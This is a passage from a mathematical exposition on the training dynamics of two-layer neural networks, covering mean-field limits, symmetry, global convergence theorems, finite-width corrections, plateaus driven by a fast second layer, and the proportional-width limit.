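
The *kernel* $H_\rho$ measures how much a training step on the input $x'$ changes the output at $x$. If the units barely move, the kernel keeps its initial value and the equation is linear in $f$. In this "lazy" training, the network performs a kind of kernel regression, which fits the labels using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The loss can still fall, but the units keep their initial random features, so they do not specialise. With the factor $1/K$, the kernel changes as the units move.

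Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, connect the two cases with a factor $\alpha/K$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the mean-field limit, and $\alpha=\sqrt K$ gives the $1/\sqrt K$ scaling. If time is scaled so that the function changes at the same speed for every $\alpha$, the units move at a speed proportional to $1/\alpha$. For smooth, bounded activation functions and a fixed second layer, the real student's output then differs from that of a fixed-kernel student by at most a constant times $d^{3/2}t^2/\alpha$. The kernel description is therefore most accurate early in training, and a student that is still learning much later can leave this regime.

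### Which symmetry is left to break

Exchanging two hidden units does not change $\rho$. The $K!$ equivalent solutions of a finite network all correspond to the same distribution, so specialisation cannot break permutation symmetry in this limit. The remaining symmetries are those of the input space.

Let $T$ be a rotation or reflection that leaves the input distribution and the target unchanged, so that $f^*(Tx)=f^*(x)$. Hajjar and Chizat (2023), in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, proved that if the starting distribution does not change when $T$ acts on all first-layer vectors, the same is true of the distribution at every later time. The reason is that a symmetric cloud of units computes a symmetric function, so its error is symmetric as well. Hence

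$$\Psi(v,Tw)=\mathbb E\big[(f-f^*)(x)\,v\,g(w\cdot T^{-1}x)\big]=\Psi(v,w).$$

If a rotation or reflection $T$ leaves the task unchanged, the distribution of units is symmetric under $T$ throughout training. Gaussian initial weights are symmetric under all rotations and reflections, so the distribution starts with this symmetry. The potential then has it too, so its gradient at $Tw$ is $T$ applied to its gradient at $w$. Units at $w$ and $Tw$ therefore move in matching ways, which preserves the symmetry.

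Mei, Montanari and Nguyen studied an extreme case, a classification task in which the two classes have the same mean and differ only in variance, so no direction in input space is special. The cloud of weight vectors stays spherically symmetric, and only the vectors' lengths change. A simulation with 800 units and 40-dimensional inputs closely followed the resulting equation for the lengths. A real network can have this symmetry only approximately, because no finite set of vectors is symmetric under all rotations.

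Symmetry can also rule out specialisation. Hajjar and Chizat consider ReLU students without additive constants and targets that are odd, $f^*(-x)=-f^*(x)$. If the second-layer weights start out symmetric around zero, the student's function also remains odd. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$, it is then

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\big(f(x)-f(-x)\big)=\tfrac12\int v\,(w\cdot x)\,d\rho,$$

which is linear in $x$ at all times, even though the units move. A teacher with erf units is odd, so an infinitely wide ReLU student learns only the best linear approximation to it. For perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1, this leaves 4.5 percent of the loss of a student with zero output. No ReLU network without additive constants can do better on this task, because the only odd functions it can represent are linear. The student approaches this linear solution exponentially fast.

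### Two teacher directions

The role of symmetry is easiest to see with two perpendicular ReLU teacher units and the target

$$f^*(x)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w^*_1\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(w^*_2\cdot x)\big].$$

The reflection that reverses $u_-$, the direction perpendicular to the bisector, swaps the two teacher vectors and leaves the target unchanged. A distribution of units that starts out symmetric under this reflection therefore always has equal mass on each side of the bisector.

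The perfect solution also has this symmetry, with half of the mass at $w^*_1$ and half at $w^*_2$. A cloud can therefore split into two clusters while remaining symmetric as a whole, whereas a student with two tied units must become asymmetric before it can learn the two teacher units separately.

A unit's starting point determines which cluster it can join. The potential is symmetric, so it exerts no force along $u_-$ on a unit with $w\cdot u_-=0$. No unit can cross this boundary, so a unit that starts closer to $w^*_1$ than to $w^*_2$ stays closer to $w^*_1$ throughout training. This holds approximately in a finite student. Of 100 randomly initialised units, the number on one side of the boundary has a standard deviation of 5, and the lengths of the vectors can compensate for the imbalance.

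The cloud still passes through a symmetric stage. Fix all second-layer weights at 1 and start from very small first-layer weights. As with two student units, almost the whole cloud first gathers on the bisector, at a length of about 0.755. Let $\delta$ be the displacement of one unit along $u_-$ and $\bar\delta$ the average over the cloud. The calculation for two units carries over and gives

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=0.298\,\delta-\tfrac12\,\bar\delta .$$

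The first term comes from the teacher and the second from the other student units. Symmetry makes $\bar\delta$ zero, so every unit leaves the bisector at the same relative rate. In a finite student, $\bar\delta$ starts slightly off zero, but averaging the equation gives $d\bar\delta/dt=-0.202\,\bar\delta$, so the imbalance between the two halves of the cloud shrinks at this stage while they separate.

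An infinitely wide student still goes through the plateau, even though it has units in every direction from the start, because hardly any of them are near a teacher vector. At $d=100$, only about one random vector in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of a given teacher vector, and adding units does not change this proportion.

### The global convergence theorem

The loss $L(\rho)=\frac12\mathbb E[(\int\phi\,d\rho-f^*)^2]$ is convex in the distribution $\rho$. Mei and colleagues (2018) point out that convexity does not guarantee success, because mass has to travel continuously. Training could not get stuck if it could move mass freely between distant points. Training stops when $\nabla\Psi=0$ wherever there is mass, but a minimum also requires that $\Psi$ takes its lowest value wherever there is mass.

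The symmetric saddle meets only the first condition. In the example with two teacher directions, when all mass is on the bisector, $\Psi$ is zero there but $-0.044$ at $w^*_1$ and $w^*_2$. Placing mass at the teacher vectors would lower the loss, but gradient descent doesn't move units toward them because the slope of $\Psi$ at the bisector is zero.

Chizat and Bach proved that training nevertheless ends at a global minimum under these conditions:

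- The unit's output is proportional to its second-layer weight $v$, which training can change without limit, or it scales with the square of all the unit's weights taken together.
- The starting distribution covers all directions. For bounded activations such as the sigmoid, for example, it can have $v=0$ and first-layer vectors everywhere. For ReLU units, it can be uniform on a sphere.
- The loss is convex in the student's output, and the activation function meets some technical smoothness conditions.
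- The distribution converges to some limit as training continues.

The theorem then implies that this limit is a global minimum. The width and the training time can also go to infinity in either order. Ordinary ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness conditions, so for them Chizat and Bach replace each weight with its signed square.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden give a less technical version of the argument. For $\phi=v\,g(w\cdot x)$, write $\Psi=v\,\psi(w)$, where $\psi(w)=\mathbb E[(f-f^*)\,g(w\cdot x)]$. A unit then moves according to

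$$\frac{dv}{dt}=-\psi(w),\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=-v\,\nabla\psi(w).$$

Suppose training converged to a distribution that is not a global minimum. The remaining units must all have $\psi=0$, since otherwise their $v$ would keep changing. Some direction without mass must therefore have $\psi\ne0$, for example a low point with $\psi<0$. The initial distribution covered all directions, and a continuous flow cannot empty a region of directions in finite time, so some units are always near this low point. Their $v$ increases until it is positive, and then they move downhill towards the low point and keep growing. This contradicts the assumption that training converged to a distribution without mass there. If $\psi$ is positive at the low point, a high point of $\psi$ attracts units with negative $v$ in the same way.

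This reasoning explains why wide students avoid the traps of narrow ones, and also why the theorem gives no rate. The theorem requires some mass near every neglected direction but sets no minimum, and a tiny mass can take very long to grow enough to affect the output. The loss falls at the rate $\int|\nabla\Psi|^2d\rho$, which is small whenever most of the mass is near a stationary point, so the theorem does not limit how long a plateau can last. It also assumes convergence, which Chizat and Bach could not prove in general.

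The theorem also does not establish how wide a finite student must be. In Chizat and Bach's example with a four-unit ReLU teacher in two dimensions, a student with five units failed, while students with 10 and 100 units succeeded. Two dimensions are a favourable case because a few units can cover all directions.

Mei and colleagues (2018) also proved that SGD with added random noise and weight decay converges in a number of steps that does not depend on the width. The noise can move units away from any point where they would otherwise get stuck, but it also shifts the final solution away from the exact minimum. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) notes that the known guarantees for this noisy training generally allow exponentially long running times.

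### How a finite network departs from the limit

At a fixed time, a finite student is close to the limit if it is wide enough. Mei and colleagues (2019) proved for online SGD with a bounded activation function and fixed second-layer weights that, up to time $t$, the losses of the two differ by at most about

$$C\,e^{Ct}\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{K}},$$

plus a term that vanishes for small steps. The constant $C$ does not depend directly on $d$. If the second layer learns too, the exponential becomes $e^{Ct^3}$.

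The factor $1/\sqrt K$ is the usual sampling error of $K$ random units. The exponential accounts for unstable states such as the symmetric saddle. The logarithmic law for plateaus applies here with $K$ in place of $d$. A finite student that starts about $1/\sqrt K$ away from such a state leaves it after a time of about $(1/2\lambda)\log K$, whereas a limiting distribution exactly at that state stays there. The bound with fixed second-layer weights is therefore useful only up to a time proportional to $\log K$, and extending that time tenfold requires raising $K$ to the tenth power.

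When the plateau's length is proportional to $\log d$, a width that grows as some power of $d$ is enough, which is tolerable. But the bound is useless for targets with a weak first signal. If a target depends on one direction with information exponent $k\ge3$, gradient flow needs a time of about $d^{(k-2)/2}$ to learn it, and the bound would require a width exponential in that time.

Glasgow and colleagues showed that a much smaller width can be enough. They compare each unit $i$ of a finite student with a copy that has the same start but moves as in the infinitely wide network. To first order, the displacement $\Delta_i$ between the two obeys

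$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt}=D_i\Delta_i-\frac1K\sum_jH_{ij}\Delta_j+\varepsilon_i .$$

The matrix $D_i$ describes how unit $i$'s velocity changes when that unit is displaced, and $H_{ij}$ describes how it changes when another unit $j$ is displaced. The sampling error $\varepsilon_i$ shrinks as the width and the number of examples grow. The older bounds replace $D_i$ with its largest value over all units and times, which produces the exponential.

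This is far too pessimistic for a one-direction target. While a unit's overlap $R$ with the target direction is small, it grows at a speed proportional to $R^{k-1}$. A small displacement grows at the relative rate $(k-1)R^{k-2}$, which is $k-1$ times the relative growth rate of $R$, so the displacement is proportional to $R^{k-1}$. As $R$ rises from $1/\sqrt d$ to 1, the displacement grows by a factor of $d^{(k-1)/2}$, which is 1,000 for $k=4$ and $d=100$. The growth is limited because the instability near the saddle is weak, even though the unit spends a long time there.

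The interaction term could still spoil this. A unit that leaves the saddle early might pass its enlarged displacement to one that leaves later, which would enlarge it again, and so on through many units. Glasgow and colleagues exclude such chains by assumption. Their general theorem requires the following:

- All student vectors have a fixed length, all second-layer weights are fixed and equal, and the activation function is smooth.
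- A displacement of one unit grows at most as a power of $d$ and of the training time $T$. Its average effect on units that are still far from the teacher vectors is at most of order $1/T$.
- The teacher has finitely many units, and the potential near each of them pulls displaced student units back.
- The symmetries of the task can carry any teacher unit to any other.

The finite student then stays close to the limit until time $T$, provided its width and training set grow as powers of $d$ and $T$. The symmetry condition allows two teacher units at any angle, or any number of perpendicular ones. However, Glasgow and colleagues verified all the conditions only for targets with one direction. The teacher there is a single unit with the same activation function as the student, an even polynomial with nonnegative Hermite coefficients and an information exponent of at least 4. The cloud splits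 into two clusters, at $w^*$ and $-w^*$, which compute the same function because the activation is even. The result does not yet cover students in which different units learn different teacher units.

It also leaves out information exponent 2, although separating two equal teacher units is a problem of this degree. At this exponent, all units leave the saddle at about the same time, which violates the condition on the average effect. Glasgow and colleagues expect that a refined argument could handle this case.

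For $d$ inputs and information exponent $k$, the proof needs at least $d^{13k}$ units and $d^{11k}$ training examples, so even ten inputs and $k=4$ would require $10^{52}$ units. The theorem establishes only that a polynomial width is enough, not a practical one. Simulations gave more encouraging results at much smaller widths. In the examples that Glasgow and colleagues discuss in most detail, which had 32 inputs and widths $K$ from 4,096 upwards, the mean squared difference between the outputs of a student and a much wider one fell at least as fast as $1/K$. This also happened for targets that violate the theorem's conditions, and a search for a counterexample found none. The experiments did not vary $d$ enough to test how the required width depends on it.

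The fixed length of the student vectors matters because, as Glasgow and colleagues argue heuristically, the limit can become misleading if the lengths are free and the activation function is homogeneous, like the ReLU or a pure power. A fraction of about $e^{-d^{(k-2)/k}}$ of all units starts with an unusually large overlap of $d^{-1/k}$. In an infinitely wide student these units exist, and their lengths grow exponentially until they dominate the output, after a time of about $d^{(k-2)/k}$. A student of polynomial width has no such units and needs a time of about $d^{(k-2)/2}$. For $k=4$ and $d=10{,}000$, the times are 100 and 10,000, up to constants. The same can happen if the second-layer weights are free to grow. The global convergence theorem relies on this kind of unlimited growth from a tiny initial mass, so its guarantee can depend on units that no real network contains.

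## Successive plateaus in infinitely wide networks

The convergence theorem for infinitely wide students puts no limit on how long a plateau lasts. But if the target depends on only one direction, the distribution of units moves simply enough to calculate the time-scales of learning. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, calculated them for labels $f^*(x)=\varphi(u^*\cdot x)$, where $u^*$ is a vector of length 1 and $\varphi$ is a function of one variable. The student has to find the direction $u^*$ and also build $\varphi$ out of many copies of its own activation function $g$. They found a series of plateaus, one for each polynomial degree in $\varphi$.

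### Two numbers for each unit

The student is $f(x)=\frac1K\sum_i a_i\,g(u_i\cdot x)$. Its first-layer vectors $u_i$ keep length 1 and start in random directions. The output weights $a_i$ (written $v$ in earlier sections) start at random values of order one. With the normalised Hermite polynomials $h_k=\mathrm{He}_k/\sqrt{k!}$, the two functions are

$$g=\sum_k\sigma_kh_k,\qquad \varphi=\sum_k\varphi_kh_k .$$

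Let $s_i=u_i\cdot u^*$ be the overlap of unit $i$ with the target direction. The interaction between two units depends on $u_i\cdot u_j$, which also involves the parts of both vectors perpendicular to $u^*$. The task does not favour any perpendicular direction, so these parts stay random, and random vectors in high dimension are almost perpendicular to one another. Hence $u_i\cdot u_j\approx s_is_j$, and the loss is

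$$L=\tfrac12\sum_kE_k^2,\qquad E_k=\varphi_k-\sigma_k\langle as^k\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the average over units. The student has learned degree $k$ when $\langle as^k\rangle$ equals $\varphi_k/\sigma_k$. Under gradient flow, each unit obeys

$$\varepsilon\frac{da}{dt}=\sum_{k\ge0}\sigma_ks^kE_k,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=a(1-s^2)\sum_{k\ge1}k\,\sigma_ks^{k-1}E_k .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate of the first layer divided by that of the second. The plateaus appear when $\varepsilon$ is small, which means the second layer learns much faster than the first.

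A small $\varepsilon$ can arise naturally in a wide network. The student's actual second-layer weights are $a_i/K$, and if these have the same learning rate as the first-layer weights, then $\varepsilon=1/K^2$, which is 0.0001 for a network with 100 units. The theory does not strictly cover this case, because it takes $K$ to infinity before making $\varepsilon$ small. A fast second layer can also help training succeed. *Leveraging the two-timescale regime to demonstrate convergence of neural networks* (Marion and Berthier, 2023) proves that it leads to a global optimum in a simple problem with one input variable, where training can otherwise fail.

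In infinite dimension every unit starts with $s=0$. Under the overlap equations for soft committee machines, a student that started without any asymmetry stayed on its plateau forever. Here the output weights differ from the beginning, which is enough to separate the units.

### The constant part and the linear part

At $s=0$, only the $k=0$ term acts on the output weights. It changes them all at the same rate until their average is $\varphi_0/\sigma_0$, and the error in the constant part decays as $e^{-\sigma_0^2t/\varepsilon}$. Each weight's deviation from the average stays the same.

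These deviations drive the next stage. If $a$ and $s$ now denote a unit's deviations from the averages, then to leading order

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{\sigma_1\varphi_1}{\varepsilon}\,s,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=\sigma_1\varphi_1\,a .$$

Each quantity makes the other grow. From $a=a_0$ and $s=0$ the solution is

$$a=a_0\cosh(\lambda t),\qquad s=\sqrt\varepsilon\,a_0\sinh(\lambda t),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_1\varphi_1}{\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

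If $\sigma_1\varphi_1$ is positive, units with above-average output weights turn towards $u^*$ and the others turn away from it. The product $as$ is positive for both groups and grows as $\frac14\sqrt\varepsilon\,a_0^2e^{2\lambda t}$. It reaches order one, and the student learns the linear part, at about

$$t=\frac{1}{4\sigma_1\varphi_1}\sqrt\varepsilon\,\log\frac1\varepsilon .$$

When $\sigma_1\varphi_1$ is negative, the formula contains $|\sigma_1\varphi_1|$. As in the escape from the symmetric saddle, the logarithm appears because a small starting value grows exponentially.

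At the end of this stage, $a$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ and $s$ is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, one unit might have $a=10$ and $s=0.1$, and another $a=-10$ and $s=-0.1$. Each contributes 1 to $\langle as\rangle$ before averaging. Their contributions to the constant part (10 and −10) and the quadratic part (0.1 and −0.1) cancel.

### Higher degrees

The times for the higher degrees follow from a short estimate. After the linear stage, $s$ is about $\sqrt\varepsilon\,a$ in size. If only the degree-$l$ terms matter, the output weights that grow obey, up to constants,

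$$\frac{da}{dt}=\varepsilon^{l/2-1}a^l .$$

For $l\ge2$ such a quantity hardly changes for a long time and then grows rapidly. It spends almost all of the stage near its starting value $a_0$, so the stage lasts about $\varepsilon^{1-l/2}a_0^{1-l}$. The previous stage ended when $as^{l-1}$ was of order one, so $a_0$ is about $\varepsilon^{-(l-1)/(2l)}$ and the stage lasts about $\varepsilon^{1/(2l)}$. Applying the same estimate at the end of the stage, where $a$ is larger, shows that the loss drops over a time of about $\varepsilon^{1/(l+1)}$.

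The table lists the resulting values for $\varepsilon=0.0001$, with $\sigma_1\varphi_1=1$ and all other constants set to 1.

| Part of the target | Time when the student learns it | Value | Duration of the drop | Fall in the loss | Size of $a$ and $s$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $\varepsilon$ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | $\frac12(\varphi_0-\sigma_0\langle a\rangle_{\text{start}})^2$ | 1 and 0.0001 |
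| Linear | $\frac14\sqrt\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 0.023 | 0.01 | $\frac12\varphi_1^2$ | 10 and 0.10 |
| Quadratic | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.10 | 0.05 | $\frac12\varphi_2^2$ | 22 and 0.22 |
| Cubic | $\varepsilon^{1/6}$ | 0.22 | 0.10 | $\frac12\varphi_3^2$ | 32 and 0.32 |
| Degree 4 | $\varepsilon^{1/8}$ | 0.32 | 0.16 | $\frac12\varphi_4^2$ | 40 and 0.40 |

From the linear part onwards, each drop lasts almost half as long as all the training before it, so the plateaus would be hard to see at this $\varepsilon$. They become clearer only slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For the quadratic part, the ratio of the drop's duration to the training time before it is $\varepsilon^{1/12}$, which falls to a tenth only at $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$.

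Simulations by Berthier and colleagues agree with this picture for degrees 0, 1 and 2. They solved the equations for ten ReLU units and a target with coefficients 1, −1 and −2/3 at those degrees. At $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ the student learned the three parts in well-separated stages, and the formula gives losses of 0.72 and 0.22 for the plateaus between them. At $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ the stages were less distinct. Higher degrees would have needed a much smaller $\varepsilon$ and too much computing time.

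The last column of the table shows that the units never align well with the target direction. An overlap of 0.32 corresponds to an angle of 71 degrees. The student combines large output weights with small overlaps, and the perpendicular parts of its many units average out. A low loss therefore does not imply that individual units are aligned with the target direction.

### Fast motion onto a surface, slow motion along it

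Berthier and colleagues use *singular perturbation theory*, which deals with differential equations in which a small number, here $\varepsilon$, multiplies one of the derivatives. The state of the whole student can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the $a$ and $s$ of every unit. The output weights react quickly, so the point first moves onto the surface where $\langle a\rangle=\varphi_0/\sigma_0$ and the constant part is correct. The overlaps then change slowly, and the point moves along the surface because the fast second layer corrects any departure from it. During this motion the loss barely changes.

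During this slide the overlaps grow until the output weights can also fit the linear part. The point then moves quickly onto a smaller surface inside the first, where $\langle as\rangle=\varphi_1/\sigma_1$ also holds, and begins another slow slide. Each further degree adds a similar condition.

One cannot simply set $\varepsilon$ to zero, because the plateaus would disappear. They exist because the output weights need time to become large. With overlaps of 0.001, the student can already fit the linear part if its output weights are around 1,000, and an infinitely fast second layer would reach such weights immediately.

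The paper derives the times for the constant and linear parts by *matched asymptotic expansion*, which constructs a separate approximation for each range of times and joins neighbouring approximations where the ranges overlap. This technique is standard but does not amount to a proof. For higher degrees, the paper proves the times only in a simplified model with a single degree, starting with $a$ and $s$ at the sizes that the previous stage should produce.

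### When the order fails

The predicted order requires nonzero Hermite coefficients in both the activation function and the target:

- If the activation function lacks a degree that the target contains, $\sigma_k=0$ but $\varphi_k\ne0$, the loss can never fall below $\varphi_k^2/2$. A ReLU has no odd degrees above 1, so a ReLU student of this type cannot learn a cubic part.
- If the target has no linear part, the overlaps stay at zero and the student learns only the constant part. Berthier and colleagues proved this for targets whose constant part is also zero, but the equation for $s$ shows that $\varphi_1=0$ is enough. A real student starts with small nonzero overlaps and can escape after a time that depends on $d$ and the information exponent.
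- If a degree in the middle is missing from the target, the units do not grow during that stage, and the next one starts from values that are too small. By the estimate above, a student of a target without a quadratic part would learn the cubic part at a time of order one instead of $\varepsilon^{1/6}$.

A unit helps the student learn degree $l$ only if $as^l$ has the same sign as $\varphi_l/\sigma_l$. In the simplified model, the student learns degree $l$ at the predicted time if a positive fraction of units has the right sign. Units with the wrong sign and a small overlap relative to their output weight become perpendicular to $u^*$ and stop contributing to learning. If all units do this, learning stops.

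After the linear stage, output weights of both signs exist, so some units are always suitable for the quadratic part. But $as^3$ has the same sign as $as$, so it has the same sign in all units that support the linear part, and a cubic coefficient of the opposite sign could leave the student without suitable units for the cubic part. In simulations, students with few units often failed to learn every part of the target.

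### Parts already learned still matter

Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, turned the first two stages into theorems. They assume that the student is infinitely wide, that all overlaps start at zero, and that $\sigma_k$ and $\varphi_k$ are positive at every degree. As stated, this excludes ReLU and erf students, whose expansions have missing degrees. The main results are:

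- The average output weight comes within about $\varepsilon^{\eta}$ of its target $\varphi_0/\sigma_0$ by the time $\eta\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)/\sigma_0^2$, for any exponent $\eta$ between 0 and 1 (not the learning rate here), up to a further error of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$.
- The student learns any fixed share of the linear part, such as 99 percent, by a time arbitrarily close to the predicted one, including the factor $1/(4\sigma_1\varphi_1)$.
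- After a larger multiple of $\sqrt\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the relative error in the linear part is down to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

The earlier argument needs correcting for the quadratic part. The simplified model leaves out the constant and linear parts on the grounds that the student has already learned them and $E_0$ and $E_1$ are almost zero. But the second layer multiplies small errors by $1/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the remaining linear error and the overlaps $s$ are both about 0.1, so the linear term changes an output weight at a rate of about $0.1\times0.1/0.0001=100$. The quadratic term contains $s^2$, so its rate is also about $0.1^2/0.0001=100$. The two terms are the same size up to constants for every small $\varepsilon$, so neither can be neglected.

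Gerbelot and Mourrat therefore replace the simplified model with one in which the quadratic part drives the units, while correcting forces on all units, recalculated at each moment, keep the constant and linear parts exactly correct. In simulations with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, the model without the constant and linear parts diverged much too early, while the new one stayed close to the equations it approximates.

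They proved the approximation only for equations that keep the leading terms up to degree 2, and only until $a$ and $s$ have grown to a fixed multiple of their values after the linear stage. Learning the quadratic part requires the output weights to grow by a factor of about $\varepsilon^{-1/12}$, which exceeds any fixed multiple when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. It is therefore still a conjecture that the student completes the quadratic stage at a time of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and the times for all higher degrees are also conjectures.

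### Units with different roles

In simulations of the new model, a small fraction of the units grow strongly and supply the quadratic part. The rest rearrange so that $\langle a\rangle$ and $\langle as\rangle$ keep the values needed for the constant and linear parts.

The growth law suggests why so few units grow. The quadratic part gives $da/dt\propto a^2$, so a large output weight grows much faster than a small one. By the time the largest weight diverges, a weight that started half as large has only doubled. The few growing units push the averages $\langle a\rangle$ and $\langle as\rangle$ away from their required values, and the other units have to compensate.

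With one target direction, the units thus take on different roles, but they all respond to the same direction $u^*$, and none becomes the counterpart of a particular teacher unit. Berthier and colleagues also wrote down the equations for targets with several directions, where each unit's overlap $s$ is a vector, but they did not analyse the plateaus in that case.

It is uncertain how large a network must be for this description to hold. The proven bound on the difference between the losses of a real and an infinite student is proportional to $1/\sqrt d+1/\sqrt K$, but for short training times $T$ it also contains a factor exponential in $T/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $T=0.1$, the exponent is about ten million. In practice the agreement is far better than the bound guarantees. Berthier and colleagues compared the equations with ordinary two-layer networks at $\varepsilon=1$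 and $10^{-3}$, and found similar loss curves with 10 units and closer ones with 50. One practical limit comes from the starting overlaps of a real student, which are about $1/\sqrt d$. In the equations for the linear stage, these overlaps are negligible only if $d$ is much larger than $1/\varepsilon$, which is 10,000 for $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

### Rival explanations of plateaus

Three older theories also explain why training proceeds in stages, but Berthier and colleagues point out that the theories differ on the mechanism. The first attributes plateaus to saddles caused by the symmetry between hidden units. The second comes from deep linear networks, which first learn the strongest patterns in the covariance between inputs and outputs, where a pattern's strength is its singular value in the covariance matrix. The third, kernel theory, applies to lazy training, where the eigenvalues of the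 fixed kernel determine how quickly the student learns each part of the target.

| Explanation | Networks it covers | What delays a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Saddles from symmetry | few hidden units | small initial differences between units, through a logarithm |
| Linear networks | linear activation, several outputs | a small singular value |
| Kernel eigenvalues | very wide, lazy training | a high degree $l$, with times of order $d^l$ |
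| Fast second layer | very wide, units that move, one target direction | a high degree $l$, with times of order $\varepsilon^{1/(2l)}$ |

The linear theory cannot explain several plateaus in the networks discussed here, because with a single output the covariance matrix has only one nonzero singular value. The theory of the fast second layer is closer to the theory of symmetric saddles. In both, the student spends a long time near a state where all units have the same overlaps, and small differences between the units grow exponentially. With a fast second layer, however, these differences are in the output weights, and the later stages follow the polynomial degrees of the target.

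The theories assume different networks, so several can be right, each for its own kind. Experiments could determine which applies to a given wide student. If the fast second layer causes the plateaus, making that layer a hundred times faster should let the student learn the linear part in roughly a tenth of the time and the quadratic part in roughly a third. A second test is to change the input dimension $d$. Under the kernel theory, doubling $d$ quadruples the number of examples needed for a quadratic part. With a fast second layer, doubling $d$ only doubles that number, because $d$ does not appear in the equations for $a$ and $s$, and online SGD needs a number of examples proportional to $d$ to follow them. Berthier and colleagues proved this proportionality for every degree up to which the predicted order holds, although the constant in their proof is exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

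## Networks whose width grows with the input dimension

The overlap equations apply to narrow students, and the mean-field limit to students so wide that their units can be treated as a continuous distribution. Many practical networks fall between these cases, with hidden layers about as wide as their inputs. Theorists model them with the *proportional limit*, in which the student and teacher each have $K$ units, and $K$ grows in fixed proportion to the input dimension $d$.

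Neither the overlap description nor the mean-field equation works well here. If $K=d$, there are more overlaps than first-layer weights. The mean-field equation tracks a distribution over a $d$-dimensional space, and a few hundred units are too few to cover a space of a few hundred dimensions. For targets with one or two directions, symmetry reduced that equation to a few numbers per unit, but a teacher with $K$ randomly oriented units has no such symmetry.

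Zhou and colleagues instead follow the statistical distribution of the overlaps. Their student and teacher have second-layer weights fixed at $1/\sqrt K$. The teacher's first-layer weights and the student's initial first-layer weights are independent standard Gaussians. The student learns from noiseless labels by online SGD, and after each step its first-layer weights are all multiplied by a common factor that keeps the average squared length of its weight vectors at $d$. The loss here omits the factor of one half, which doubles both the loss and the step size for a given $\eta$.

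### Moments of the overlaps

The distribution of the overlaps enters the theory through its moments,

$$R_p=\frac1K\sum_{i,m}R_{im}^{\,p},\qquad Q_p=\frac1K\sum_{i,k}Q_{ik}^{\,p},\qquad T_p=\frac1K\sum_{n,m}T_{nm}^{\,p}.$$

Each moment belongs to one degree of the Hermite expansion. The average product of two units' outputs is a sum of powers of their overlap, so for vectors of squared length $d$ the loss is

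$$L=\sum_{\ell\ge1}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\,\big(T_\ell-2R_\ell+Q_\ell\big).$$

The constant parts of student and teacher are equal and cancel. At a random start, the overlaps of units with themselves contribute 1 to each of $T_\ell$ and $Q_\ell$, and the contributions from pairs of different units cancel on average, so every bracket is 2. The mean square of a ReLU's output is $\frac12$, to which its constant part contributes $\frac1{2\pi}$, so the initial loss is $2\big(\frac12-\frac1{2\pi}\big)\approx0.682$.

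The loss then falls in stages. The third column of the table gives rough times for a ReLU student with $K=d=400$ and $\eta=0.1$, calculated from the formulas derived below, using their constants as written.

| What the student learns | Examples needed at fixed $\eta$ | Example | ReLU loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear part | $d/\eta$ | $4\times10^3$ | 0.182 |
| Quadratic part | $d^2/\eta$ | $2.5\times10^6$ | 0.0225 |
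| Single teacher units | $K^3/(\eta\log K)$ | $2.5\times10^8$ | close to 0 |

### The linear part, learned without a tie

The first moments obey equations of their own:

$$\frac{dR_1}{dn}=\frac{2\eta\mu_1^2}{d}(T_1-R_1),\qquad \frac{dQ_1}{dn}=\frac{4\eta\mu_1^2}{d}(R_1-Q_1).$$

The two equations follow from Saad and Solla's equations by keeping the terms that matter over $d/\eta$ examples, and they need no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But Zhou and colleagues assume that the moments of a large network follow their averages, which earlier work proved only for narrow networks. Combining the two equations shows that the linear part of the loss decays as $e^{-4\eta\mu_1^2n/d}$, or $e^{-\eta n/d}$ for ReLU units.

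This stage makes the hidden units alike in a narrow student with small initial weights, but it hardly changes them here. The sum of the student's weight vectors has to match the sum of the teacher's, and the two sums initially differ by a vector of length about $\sqrt{2Kd}$. All $K$ units share the correction equally, so each moves by only a fraction $\sqrt{2/K}$ of its length, or 7 percent for 400 units. Together the units learn the average feature while still pointing in very different directions.

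### The quadratic part, learned up to a rotation

The second moments change about $d$ times more slowly. Their equations contain sums over triangles of units, such as $\sum R_{jm}R_{im}T_{ij}$, which the moments alone do not determine. To evaluate these sums, Zhou and colleagues assume that the overlaps between different units are jointly Gaussian until specialisation begins. They call this *Gaussian closure*. All the required averages then depend on the first two moments, and the result is

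$$\frac{dR_2}{dn}=\frac{4\eta\mu_2^2}{d^2}\Big[T_2-Q_2+\frac dK R_2(Q_2-R_2)\Big],$$

$$\frac{dQ_2}{dn}=\frac{8\eta\mu_2^2}{d^2}\Big[2(R_2-Q_2)+\frac dK(R_2+T_2-2Q_2)+\frac dK Q_2(Q_2-R_2)\Big].$$

The assumption holds for random initial weights in large networks. Nobody has proved that training preserves it, but simulations support it. Histograms of the overlaps stayed close to a bell curve throughout this stage, and the calculated loss followed the simulated loss down to the plateau in networks with 400 units and 100 inputs.

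The flow stops when $R_2=Q_2=T_2$. Together with the linear stage, this means that

$$\sum_i w_i=\sum_m w^*_m,\qquad \sum_i w_iw_i^{\top}=\sum_m w^*_m w^{*\top}_m .$$

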